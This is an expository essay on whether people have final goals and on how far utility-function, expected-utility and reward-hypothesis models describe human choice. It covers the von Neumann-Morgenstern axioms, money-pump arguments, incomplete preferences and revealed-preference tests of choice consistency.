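# Do humans have final goals? Choice, learned values and the limits of utility-function models of people

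## What would it mean for a person to have a final goal?

A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something she wants because she expects it to bring about something else. Most of what people want day to day is instrumental, and the simplest way to find the further reason is to keep asking why. A bus driver gets up at five to get to work, and she works to earn money for rent and groceries, which she needs for her two children. If someone then asks why she wants her children to do well, she will probably find the question strange. Her children's doing well looks like a final goal, while getting up, working and earning are instrumental goals. Other writers call final goals terminal goals, terminal values, ends or intrinsic desires, and mean much the same.

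Whether people have final goals matters to several sciences. Economics and decision theory often describe a person as maximising a single utility function, and much psychology and neuroscience describes a person as maximising reward. Both descriptions seem to imply that the person has a settled list of final goals, but whether they do imply this needs careful examination.

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, David Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. Hume noted that the man might also say he wants health because it keeps him fit for his work, which earns him money, which buys pleasure. A person can want one thing for two reasons at once, though Hume thought every chain of reasons must stop somewhere.

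A goal can also be both final and instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a father who wants his child to fare well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. His goal is final as long as he wants it at least partly for itself. People can also want something because it is an instance of a goal rather than a means to it. A person who wants to be tolerant, and so does not yell at the drunk under the window, is being tolerant by keeping quiet, not using silence to produce tolerance later. Much of family life is like that. When the driver reads to her children at bedtime, the reading may simply be part of their doing well.

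### Preferences, utilities, rewards and values

A preference is a ranking of one option above another by a particular person. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the person ranks options by the numbers. If the driver prefers the day shift to the late shift, and the late shift to no job, then 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 900, 2 and 0. Under risk the numbers have more work to do. The person then ranks actions by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the action makes each one:

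EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Now the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order, but the numbers still do not measure pleasure. Economists once used "utility" to mean pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should use only rankings. The numbers also do not show why a person ranks things as she does. A second driver, who has no children and loves driving, could rank the three options in the same order and get the same 3, 2 and 1.

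Reward belongs to a different tradition, reinforcement learning, which studies how animals and machines learn from the results of what they do. A reward signal is the moment-by-moment quantity that a learning system uses to strengthen or weaken what it just did. A reward function is the rule that sets the reward for each outcome. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, gives chocolate a value of 10 and the fridge a value of zero. For someone who believes that opening the fridge leads to chocolate nine times in ten, opening it has an expected value of 9. Rigoli treats any outcome with a nonzero value as an end, and an outcome with a value of zero as at most a means.

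On that definition, a reward function is almost a weighted list of final goals. Rigoli sees a problem with this. People in a laboratory will work hard at naming words or colours because a researcher asked them to, and nobody knows whether they want success at the task for itself, or want to feel capable, escape boredom or please the researcher. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, argue that people can give value to new and quite abstract outcomes when a goal requires it. At first they hold the goal in working memory, and with practice they compress it into a simple rule that they apply automatically. So an outcome can function as a reward during an experiment even if the person wouldn't miss it the next day.

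Values, in the everyday sense, are what a person cares about, such as family, honesty, a faith or a football club. Whether they can be written down as a utility function is an open question, so the definition should not assume an answer. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher order behavior* notes that psychologists tend to call what energises behaviour "motives" or "needs", and what directs it "goals" or "values". Philosophers often require more than direction. According to the survey in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ* (Tenen, 2022), David Lewis takes valuing a thing to be desiring to desire it, and T. M. Scanlon takes it to involve seeing oneself as having reasons to act in certain ways towards it. On either account, a smoker can want a cigarette without valuing it.

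### Utilities attach to outcomes

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) used a toy decision-maker to show the role of final goals in a decision. The decision-maker's sister has pneumonia. The outcome has utility 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. Her probability of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. Giving her penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, while withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3, so the decision-maker gives it to her.

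Penicillin has no utility of its own in the model. Outcomes have utilities, actions have expected utilities, and only beliefs about what leads to what connect the two. If the decision-maker came to believe that penicillin caused pneumonia, the expected utility of giving it would fall sharply, but the utility function would not change. An "outcome", however, has to include everything that follows from an action. A brother who would let his sister die if saving her destroyed the Earth still wants her to live for her own sake. He would let her die because he is comparing complete outcomes, and the one in which the Earth is destroyed is far worse.

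Yudkowsky uses the distinction against an old argument that everyone is selfish. An egoist claims that a mother who seems to care about her son really wants only the pleasant belief that he is well. Someone objects that a mother might die pushing her son out of the path of a truck. The egoist replies that she must still have valued that choice above the others. The egoist has now switched from a claim about which outcomes have utility (only states of one's own mind) to a claim about the expected utility of an action. In the toy model, an agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, whatever the agent cares about, so the fact that the mother valued her choice most is no evidence about what she wanted.

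Yudkowsky thinks terminal and instrumental values are much less neatly separated in people than in the model. English uses "want" both for saving a sister and for giving her penicillin. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same kind of conviction, though the first may rest on a belief about crime. Blurring the two kinds of value can be useful. If money reliably leads to good things, treating money as good saves working out the consequences each time, and people mostly drop the shortcut when the link breaks. They don't drive to the shop for chocolate after hearing that it has none. But the habit makes it hard to tell what a person finally cares about. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* warns that a sum of instrumental values may count the same good more than once, so adding up everything she values won't give the answer. If the driver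 values her wage and her rent for her children's sake, adding both to her children's welfare counts that welfare three times.

Yudkowsky's evidence for this picture of the mind is how people talk and argue. That evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much of the confusion is in people's language and how much is in their desires themselves.

### What "people maximise utility" can mean

In the most modest sense, to say that a person has a final goal is to give an as-if description: they behave as a maximiser would, whatever happens in their mind. This requires only choice consistency, the degree to which a set of choices could all have come from maximising one utility function, and mathematicians have worked out which conditions the choices must meet. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, makes a strong case for reading the theory this way. People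 choose out of habit, impulse, duty and calculation, and psychologists disagree about how. An economist who wants to predict choices doesn't have to commit to any one account of their causes, and the same mathematics has proved useful for rats and pigeons.

Thoma also objects to how detailed preferences must be for the theory to fit. The description of each option must include whatever affects the choice, so a preference for coffee becomes a preference for coffee in the morning, on a day when one is not running late, with enough left for the flatmate. It is much harder to believe that people have a separate attitude to every such situation than that they like coffee.

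The worry about as-if descriptions is that they are too easy to construct. In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Kaj Sotala (2010) grants that some extremely complex utility function could model a person's preferences. But he points out that endlessly many other models could too, and asks which is most useful and least likely to mislead. One commenter answered that economists' simple utility model does rather well by that standard, since it predicts that price ceilings cause shortages and that subsidies to buyers raise prices.

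A bolder claim is that the brain stores something like a utility for each option, and that people choose by comparing these utilities. A more moderate view is that preferences are real mental states, a person's overall judgements of how the options compare. Hausman (2024) defends this view against Thoma in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*. One can hold it without supposing that the brain stores utilities. One point in its favour is that people have preferences about things they cannot choose between, such as which prize they win in a lottery.

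The sentence could instead express a standard of rationality, that a person ought to choose as an expected-utility maximiser would. Inconsistent choices are direct evidence against the as-if description, but a defender of the standard can call them mistakes, which don't refute the standard any more than wrong sums refute arithmetic. Brain recordings can test claims about mechanism, but not the as-if description. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that even the meaning of "utility" should depend on how the theory is used, with the mental reading better for describing people and the behavioural reading necessary for the normative use.

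All three claims are compatible with a person having no real final goals. A creature that acts purely from habit might choose with perfect consistency. Conversely, the driver might love her children for their own sakes but choose erratically all week because she is tired.

### Some final goals, or one fixed set

The claim that people have some final goals is modest. Nearly everyone agrees that people want pleasure for its own sake, and many plausibly want their children's welfare or an end to injustice in the same way. A much stronger claim is that each person has one fixed set of final goals which, together with their beliefs, explains everything else they want. The set might change with age, contain conflicts that the person has no settled way of resolving, or leave much of their behaviour unexplained. In any of these cases the stronger claim would be false, but people could still have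 some final goals.

Psychological hedonists claim that pleasure is people's only final goal and that it is innate. They therefore have to explain away many apparent exceptions. For example, if a fan of the Columbus Blue Jackets wants the team to win for its own sake, then the fan has a final goal other than pleasure, and one the fan was not born with.

### How to tell

The most direct test is to take away whatever a want serves and see whether the want persists. Researchers on animal learning use a strict version, the devaluation test, in which they make the original reward worthless and check whether the animal still seeks the thing linked to it. Looser versions occur in everyday life. Suppose the driver's children grow up and she inherits enough money to stop working. If she quits the next week, driving was a means. If she carries on, it may have become a final goal, but she might be there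 out of habit or for the company in the canteen, and those explanations would have to be ruled out first.

Tenen shows that easier signs of valuing something for itself are unreliable. People often refuse substitutes for what they value in itself, but Candace, who has lost a ring her partner got from a grandmother, may insist on finding that very ring while caring about it only for her partner's sake. A listener can also value a song on the radio for itself and be content to hear it again a few minutes later. Strong feeling is weak evidence too, since people scowl at a car that has just broken down.

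Heirlooms are harder to judge. The owner of such a ring would probably stop cherishing it on learning that it had never belonged to the grandmother. This looks like failing the test, and some philosophers conclude that people do not value heirlooms for their own sakes. That does not follow if Korsgaard (2012) is right, in *Two distinctions in goodness*, that the difference between ends and means is separate from the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. The owner could then want the ring for its own sake even though its worth depends on its history. The test should be to imagine the ring with the same history but without its effects.

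Another sign of a final goal is stability across time and situations, but it is easy to misread. A person can want new skates for months while thinking of them only now and then, and a parent may do less for a child on a sleepy evening without caring any less. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, report that people grow strongly attached to goals they have selected. They argue that this stubbornness is useful because it saves mental effort, protects the goal from interference and keeps people going when no reward is in sight. But someone could be just as stubborn about finishing a degree they want only for the salary, so persistence does not show that a goal is final. A passing enthusiasm may also be final while it lasts. Instability does count against the large claim, which requires a person's set of final goals to be fixed.

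The large claim also requires final goals to explain a person's other wants. The driver's concern for her children, together with her beliefs about wages and landlords, explains why she sets her alarm clock. If those beliefs change, the wants that rest on them should change too. She may also enjoy whistling at the wheel for itself, but that explains nothing else she does. Anyone can account for any act by supposing a want for exactly that act, so a proposed final goal is useful only if it helps predict something further, such as whether she would move house if the depot moved.

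The main positions on human goals would explain differently why the driver who inherits money keeps driving. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) argues that tastes can usefully be treated as stable over time and the same for everybody. Stigler and Becker would therefore look for a change in costs or skills. For example, years of driving may have made each hour of it yield more of what she always wanted, as years of listening do for an hour of music. They admit that this can't be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. Rigoli starts from innate drives and adds learning, so driving, once neutral to her, could have become an acquired incentive, something she now seeks for itself. Other psychologists would call her wish to stay a constructed preference, which she forms when somebody asks and which depends partly on whether they ask about giving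 up the job or about having her mornings free. There may also be no sharp line between what she wants for itself and what she wants as a means. The work keeps her busy, being busy keeps her cheerful, and being cheerful makes her like the work.

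## When can behaviour be described as maximising a utility function?

Under the as-if reading, people maximise utility if their choices fit together in the right way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s what the right way is when outcomes are uncertain. They considered a person who ranks lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. The ranking has to meet four conditions, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms:

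- Completeness: for any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then she likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if she ranks L above M and M above N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M.
- Independence: she likes L at least as much as M if and only if she still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third lottery N.

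The theorem is that a person's ranking meets all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always ranks lotteries by expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. People dispute the axioms and what follows about someone who satisfies them, but the mathematics is settled, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains proofs that a computer has checked.

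Independence is the axiom that people seem to break most readily. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend it by imagining a person who must choose between two mixtures after a coin has been tossed and the result hidden. If it landed heads, she gets N whatever she chooses. If it landed tails, she gets L or M, and she prefers L, so she should choose the mixture that contains L. This argument seems persuasive, but Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes someone who would rather have $1 million for sure than a one-in-two chance of $3 million, and would also rather have a one-in-three chance of $3 million than a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed in. If nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires U($1m) to be more than half of U($3m), and the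 second requires it to be less than half, so no utility function over amounts of money can fit both choices. Many people choose this way in a similar problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

Continuity has its own awkward cases. A person may refuse to accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get two candy bars instead of one. No mixture of two candy bars and death would then be as good to her as one candy bar. (It's not clear that many people really are like this, since they cross roads to buy sweets.)

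### Measuring a utility

Suppose a woman likes a trip better than a concert, and a concert better than staying at home. Give the trip a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. To find the number for the concert, offer her a choice between the concert for sure and a gamble that gives her the trip with some probability and otherwise leaves her at home. She takes the gamble when the chance of the trip is 90% and the concert when it is 20%. By continuity, there must be a point in between where she doesn't mind which she gets. If that point is 60%, then

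U(concert) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

The number is useful because it implies how she should choose between options she has not yet faced. She might be offered a choice between a 50% chance of the concert and a 25% chance of the trip, with home as the alternative in both cases. The expected utilities are 0.3 and 0.25, so she should take the chance of the concert. If she takes the chance of the trip instead, and her preferences haven't changed, she has broken one of the axioms.

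Someone could equally well give home a utility of 20 and the trip 100, and the concert would then get 68. On both scales, the step from home to the concert is one and a half times the step from the concert to the trip. Only such comparisons between gaps stay the same when the scale changes, so the original number does not mean that she would enjoy the concert 60% as much as the trip.

### A utility function for any behaviour

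The prediction about the concert works only because "the concert" means the same thing in both choices. The axioms don't guarantee this. Gustafsson considers a man who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a circle, which violates transitivity. But he may think that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and respectable when the alternative is Rome. Staying at home then counts as two different outcomes, and his preferences no longer form a circle.

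This seems a fair description of the man, but we can redescribe any set of choices in the same way. If she takes the 25% chance of the trip after all, perhaps a trip won against long odds is a different and better outcome than an ordinary trip. If we can divide outcomes as finely as we like, no behaviour could violate the axioms.

Any creature that always does the same thing in the same situation can be described as maximising its total reward. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show this by assigning a reward of +1 to whatever the creature does in each situation and −1 to everything else it could have done. A man who comes home, hangs up his coat, waters a plastic plant and goes to bed gets a total of +4, and would have got 2 points less if he had left the plant alone. The method works equally well for a sleepwalker. But it can't predict behaviour, because the rewards can only be assigned after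 watching what the creature does. If someone took the plastic plant away, we couldn't use the man's existing rewards to predict whether he would replace it.

Hodgson (2025), in *Altruism and morality*, criticises economics because it can describe any behaviour as maximising utility. If a diner orders steak one day and fish the next, an economist can say that she saw a report about mad cow disease in between. If someone takes an option worth $4 over one worth $5, the economist can say that she may enjoy losing. Nobody can observe utility directly, so nobody can show that she failed to maximise it. Hodgson quotes the economist Ronald Coase, who said that talk of maximising utility "tells us nothing about the purposes" for which people engage in economic activity. Some defenders of the theory have come close to agreeing. Herbert Gintis and Dirk Helbing wrote that the rational choice model "expresses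 but does not explain individual preferences", and that a person who fits it need not be trying to maximise anything. One economist thought the model could apply even to bacteria, and Hodgson considers this breadth a bad sign in a theory of human motives.

Hodgson's argument about altruism is weaker. He argues that a utility maximiser cannot be an altruist, because altruism may require sacrifice and a maximiser never chooses a loss of utility. But as Yudkowsky's reply to the egoist shows, a person can maximise utility whatever she cares about, even if that requires great personal sacrifice.

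The complaint about explanation does not depend on that argument. In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Sotala quotes the philosopher Tim van Gelder's criticism that utility theories don't explain what gives an outcome its utility. Van Gelder adds that they treat utilities as static, so they can't explain why wants change, and that they don't explain deliberation, such as why a person who thinks for longer may choose differently. When commenters defended simple utility models, Sotala conceded that they can be useful, as long as people remember that they are simplifications suited to certain situations.

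### Restrictions restore the content

Defenders of utility models can fairly answer the charge of emptiness by comparing their models to Newton's second law, which also predicts nothing until somebody specifies the forces. Physicists do not usually consider this a flaw. A utility model becomes testable once somebody specifies what utility may depend on. If it may depend only on how much money a person ends up with, and she prefers more money to less, then taking $4 over $5 refutes the model. Economists use restrictions of this sort to test whether shopping and portfolio choices are consistent.

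Hodgson anticipates the answer and points out that the economist Gary Becker's well-known predictions about human behaviour all depended on assumptions that Becker added to utility maximisation. He is right, so the added assumptions deserve a good share of the credit when a prediction succeeds. The framework still has some value, and Hodgson allows that it may be a reasonable place to start.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show how much each restriction adds when a person makes a series of choices over time. With only the four axioms, every complete history of events can have its own utility, unrelated to the utility of any other history. They then add three restrictions, each stronger than the last:

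| Restriction | What it requires | Form of the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past makes no difference to how she ranks possible futures from her present situation | Each step adds a reward and multiplies the value of everything after it |
| Additivity | She can judge each part of a history separately from the rest | Each step adds a reward, and utility is the sum |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the starting point and the end point matter | Utility is the value of the end state minus the value of the starting state |

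Chess, tennis and freestyle swimming fit the last row, because a win counts the same however the competitor achieved it. Figure skating does not, because the judges score the whole performance. Many human goals look more like skating. For example, a climber who wants to have climbed a mountain would usually turn down a helicopter ride to the summit.

Even these restrictions rule out less behaviour if situations can be described in more detail. Suppose someone likes to have fish for dinner if she had steak for lunch, and steak if she had fish. She violates memorylessness if her situation at dinner is described only as "in a restaurant with a menu", but not if the description includes what she had for lunch. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh themselves suggest adding information about the past to the situation when a goal won't fit otherwise. This is often sensible, but each addition makes the model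 compatible with more behaviour and so harder to refute. Anyone defending the model therefore has to decide what may count as part of an outcome before looking at the choices. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. But applying this rule requires a view about what people may reasonably care about, which the axioms alone do not supply.

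### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in reinforcement learning, is a bolder claim than the theorem. According to the hypothesis, everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received moment by moment. If this is true of people, a list of rewards could in principle capture everything a person wants.

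In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) try to find exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories and of lotteries over them, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. If the ranking meets the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, a reward trivially exists, because each step's reward can be defined as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But a person might need to remember her entire life to work out such a reward. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, they need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

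The fifth axiom applies when the same step, t, comes before two different futures, A and B. It requires the preference for "t, then A" over "t, then B" to be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B, where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. Strength of preference has a precise meaning here because the person is ranking gambles. If t is an hour in a queue and γ(t) is 1, she is indifferent between two coin tosses. The first gives her either the queue followed by a concert or a quiet evening with no queue. The second gives her either the queue followed by a quiet evening or a concert with no queue. Both tosses involve the same queue, concert and quiet evening, and she doesn't mind which of the two pleasures comes after the queue.

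Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking meets all five axioms if and only if its utilities take the form

U(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × U(h),

where r(t) is the reward for step t and h is whatever follows. They intend this as neither a vindication nor a refutation, but as a full list of what the hypothesis takes for granted.

Some ordinary goals fail the test. The woman who wants whichever dish she did not have at lunch prefers fish after steak and steak after fish. A positive γ can shrink a preference but never reverse it, and a γ of 0 would make her indifferent, so no value fits her. Goals with a minimum standard can also fail. Suppose someone wants to earn as much as possible while keeping her average time at home above some floor. She prefers a lower-paid job above the floor to a well-paid job below it. Now suppose each job is instead offered as a coin flip between that job and a third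 one that leaves plenty of time at home. Both gambles may be above the floor on average, in which case she prefers the one with the well-paid job. This reversal violates independence.

Psychologists have collected many examples of people choosing irrationally. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a person's goal from their behaviour in pursuing it, since someone can have an orderly goal and pursue it badly. On this view, evidence of mistakes does not count against the hypothesis. However, their proof that a reward exists presumes that goals can be rationally expressed, and someone studying people wants to know whether human goals meet that condition.

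*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) concludes that a reward function can express only goals that involve no incomparable or incommensurable goods. Two goods are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good, which some philosophers think is true of happiness and justice. Two goods are incommensurable if they share no unit of measurement, as with a walk on the beach and breakfast. The philosopher Ruth Chang observes that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as length or mass.

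Completeness directly rules out incomparable goods, so that point is hard to deny, but the point about incommensurable goods seems weaker. The concert and the trip also had no common unit until the woman ranked some gambles, which was enough to construct one using the theorem. If someone can rank every gamble over walks and breakfasts, her choices will fit a single scale even if she finds the idea of one absurd. It remains unclear whether people can always produce such rankings.

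### Does rationality require a utility function?

Robert Aumann, who did early work on utility without completeness, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, 2026). In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson discusses a standard example in which someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist doesn't think either career is at least as good as the other.

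Adding a modest signing bonus to the law job would test whether she is indifferent between law and music. If she were, the bonus would make her prefer law, just as an extra dollar would decide between two identical piles of money. If she still can't rank law with the bonus against music, she has a gap in her preferences. No utility function fits her then, because music would need the same number as law and the same number as law with the bonus, and those two numbers have to differ because she prefers law with the bonus to law without it.

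A defender of completeness can say that she is making a mistake that could cost her money. The usual way to show this is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person paying for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson introduces the idea with a professor whose preferences form a cycle. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post, because it pays so much more, to the full professorship. A dean who charges $20 for each swap can return him to his original contract after three swaps, $60 poorer.

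A professor who saw the whole scheme coming would stop partway, so Gustafsson builds a version that works even on someone with foresight. The dean offers to let the professor keep his full professorship for $20. If he refuses, the dean will offer to exchange it for the associate post, and if he refuses that, for the assistant post. The professor reasons backwards. He would accept the last offer, so refusing the second would leave him with the assistant post. He prefers the associate post to that, so he would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave him with the associate post, and he would rather pay $20 to remain a full professor. He pays, although he could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers. This is a strong argument against circular preferences, and it does not assume completeness.

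The would-be clarinettist is much harder to pump. Suppose she has an offer of law with a bonus, and someone offers her music in exchange. She may accept, since she does not prefer what she has. If he then offers her law without the bonus in exchange for music, she may accept that too, and she will have lost the bonus for nothing. But her preferences never required her to make either trade. She can avoid the loss by never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, she refuses law without the bonus because she has already turned down law with it, and she becomes a clarinettist.

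The rule never makes her act against her own preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive and she knows which trades are coming. Suppose it did. It would forbid some option Y because Y is worse than an option X that she turned down earlier, and leave her only with an option Z that is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. So when she gave up X, every option she could still get was worse than X, and since she knew which trades were coming, she would have kept X.

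Gustafsson thinks that she can still be forced to pay. In his more elaborate pump, she starts with law and a full bonus, and four decisions may follow:

1. She can settle for law with half the bonus, or go on.
2. She can settle for law with no bonus, or go on.
3. She can settle for music with a small stipend, or go on.
4. She chooses between law with the full bonus and music with no stipend.

At the last step she has no preference, so she might choose either. Going on from step 3 therefore risks music with no stipend, which is worse than music with a stipend, and can't get her anything she prefers to music with a stipend. Gustafsson argues that she should avoid the risk and take the stipend. At step 2 she would then be choosing between law with no bonus and music with a stipend, which she can't rank, so she might take either. Going on from step 1 therefore risks law with no bonus, and can't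 get her anything she prefers to law with half the bonus. So she takes half the bonus at step 1, though she could have kept all of it by refusing each offer and choosing law at the end.

If she follows the rule, the argument fails. Once she has refused half the bonus, she will not accept law with no bonus at step 2, and once she has refused music with a stipend, she will not accept music without one at step 4. She ends up with either law and the full bonus or music and a stipend, and neither is worse than what she turned down. It seems odd to insist that she protect herself from a bad choice when she can simply decide not to make it.

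Gustafsson considers a similar rule, which is to stick to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. He grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required people to follow this rule, but he denies that it does. He argues that at step 4 the stipend is gone and she has only two options left, neither of which she prefers to the other. What she refused earlier is a sunk cost, like a non-refundable ticket for a play she no longer wants to see. This argument relies on his principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach at that point. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies this principle as the assumption that critics should reject.

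The disagreement is about whether rationality governs only each choice in isolation or can also govern a way of acting over time. On the first view, nothing can be wrong with taking music without the stipend at step 4, and Gustafsson has a reasonable argument. On the second, the woman has a policy that never conflicts with her preferences or loses her anything she values. The second view seems more plausible for creatures who remember what they have done. At the very least, a money pump was supposed to show that gaps lead to loss, and they don't for a person who reliably follows the rule.

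Gustafsson also defends completeness against the worry that nobody could have an opinion about every pair of possible lives. A calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum in advance. Completeness likewise requires only that a person would arrive at a ranking if she compared the options, which is much less demanding than already having every ranking. This defence doesn't help with the clarinettist, though, since she has compared the careers at length and still has no ranking.

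### Theorems about self-defeating choices

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, they can be represented as maximising expected utility. It does not address exploitation or loss, so it is not an example of what some writers have claimed exists: a theorem showing that anyone who does not maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a plan she considers worse than another she could have followed.

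The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closer. It concerns plans that specify what to do after each possible observation. A plan is dominated if some other plan does better in at least one possible state of the world and worse in none. According to the theorem, a plan is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every state a positive chance. For example, suppose a picnic indoors is worth 4 in any weather, while one outdoors is worth 10 if it's dry and 0 if it rains. Neither dominates the other. Indoors is best for someone who thinks rain is more than 60% likely, and outdoors is best for someone who thinks it is less likely. A picnic in a leaky tent, worth 3 in any weather, is never best because the indoor picnic dominates it.

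But the example started with the numbers 4, 10, 0 and 3, and a person has such numbers only if she can already rank the outcomes. The theorem assumes that her preferences are complete and transitive. Defenders reply that money pumps can justify these assumptions. A trader can exploit her if her preferences run in a circle. If they have a gap, so that she can't rank two options, he can swap one for the other in whichever direction suits him, since she has no preference and presumably won't object. Once she has removed the gaps and circles, defenders say, the theorem applies. The argument about gaps is the weak step, because someone who can't rank law against music may still object very strongly to a stranger swapping one for the other. She can use the rule about options already turned down to decide when to refuse. Ruling out circles also doesn't fully establish transitivity.

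A better argument for the defenders is that when the clarinettist follows the rule, she behaves for the rest of that series of trades much as if she had ranked music above law all along. An observer of that series alone might well find a utility function that fits. On another occasion, with the same preferences, she could have kept the law job, and the observer would have found a different function. So her behaviour can look like maximisation in each episode without any one utility function covering them all, and the more gaps her preferences have, the further she may be from maximising a single function.

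None of this shows how people actually behave. One commenter on Sotala's essay asked why nobody has got rich by pumping money out of people if they lack utility functions, and suggested that most people ignore clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick. This wouldn't trouble Gustafsson, who thinks that whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. But if people do ignore such bets, ordinary life puts little pressure on them to remove the gaps and cycles from their preferences.

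### Utility without completeness

Something like utility can still describe a person whose preferences are incomplete. She may have a set of utility functions, and she prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. The clarinettist might have one function that gives more weight to security and another that gives more weight to playing. Both rank law with a bonus above law without one, so she prefers law with the bonus. But they rank law and music in opposite orders, so she has no preference between those two. This seems a fair description of someone with several final goals and no settled way to trade them off.

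Incomplete preferences also make evidence from choices harder to interpret. Experimenters usually make people choose, without letting them say that they can't compare the options. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), this can make a fully rational person look less than rational, because forced answers may vary between occasions without reflecting any preference. Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, argue that when preferences are incomplete, it can even be rational to respond differently to two descriptions of the same options.

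Allowing incomplete preferences again risks making the theory empty. If every inconsistent choice might come from a gap in someone's preferences, inconsistency refutes very little. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* proves that without completeness, checking whether someone's choices fit the theory becomes computationally hard and may even require an infinite amount of data. The ordinary theory, which assumes completeness and a fixed list of outcomes, is much easier to refute.

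## How consistent are people's choices when they are tested?

Economists have tested the as-if description on schoolchildren, students, supermarket customers and a broad sample of Dutch adults. They usually assume that utility depends only on quantities, such as how much fruit a person takes home or how much money she gets if a coin lands heads, and that she prefers more to less.

### Reading preferences from purchases

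Paul Samuelson showed in 1938 how to study rational choice from purchases, without measuring utility. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, she reveals that she likes the first more, because she could have bought the other one and added something to it.

Suppose a shopper visits two markets. At the first, an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. At the second, an apple costs 2 and a pear costs 1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. She spends 10 each time, but at either market the basket she bought at the other would have cost only 8. Her first purchase therefore reveals a preference for the basket with more pears, and her second reveals the opposite preference. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit can fit both purchases.

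The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids such conflicts. If a shopper's choices reveal, directly or through a chain of other purchases, that she likes basket A at least as much as basket B, she must never buy B when A is cheaper. The economist S. N. Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases fits some continuous, increasing utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP.

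Almost everyone who makes enough choices breaks GARP at least once, so economists also measure how badly. To calculate Afriat's cost-efficiency index, they suppose that the shopper had only a fraction of what she spent, and count a basket as rejected only if she could have afforded it with the smaller sum. The index is the largest fraction at which the conflicts disappear. It is 0.8 in the example, because with 8 to spend instead of 10, she could only just have afforded the other basket, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference. If the rejected baskets had cost 8 at one market and 9.5 at the other, the index would be 0.95, because discounting either of the two conflicting choices removes the conflict.

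An index of 0.95 means that, under some utility function, she never turned down a better basket that was more than 5% cheaper. Economists often treat the 5% shortfall from 1 as an upper limit on the money she wasted. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another measure, based on how much money a trader could take from her. He could buy each basket at the market where it costs 8 and sell it to her at the one where she pays 10, earning 4 of the 20 she spends, or 20%.

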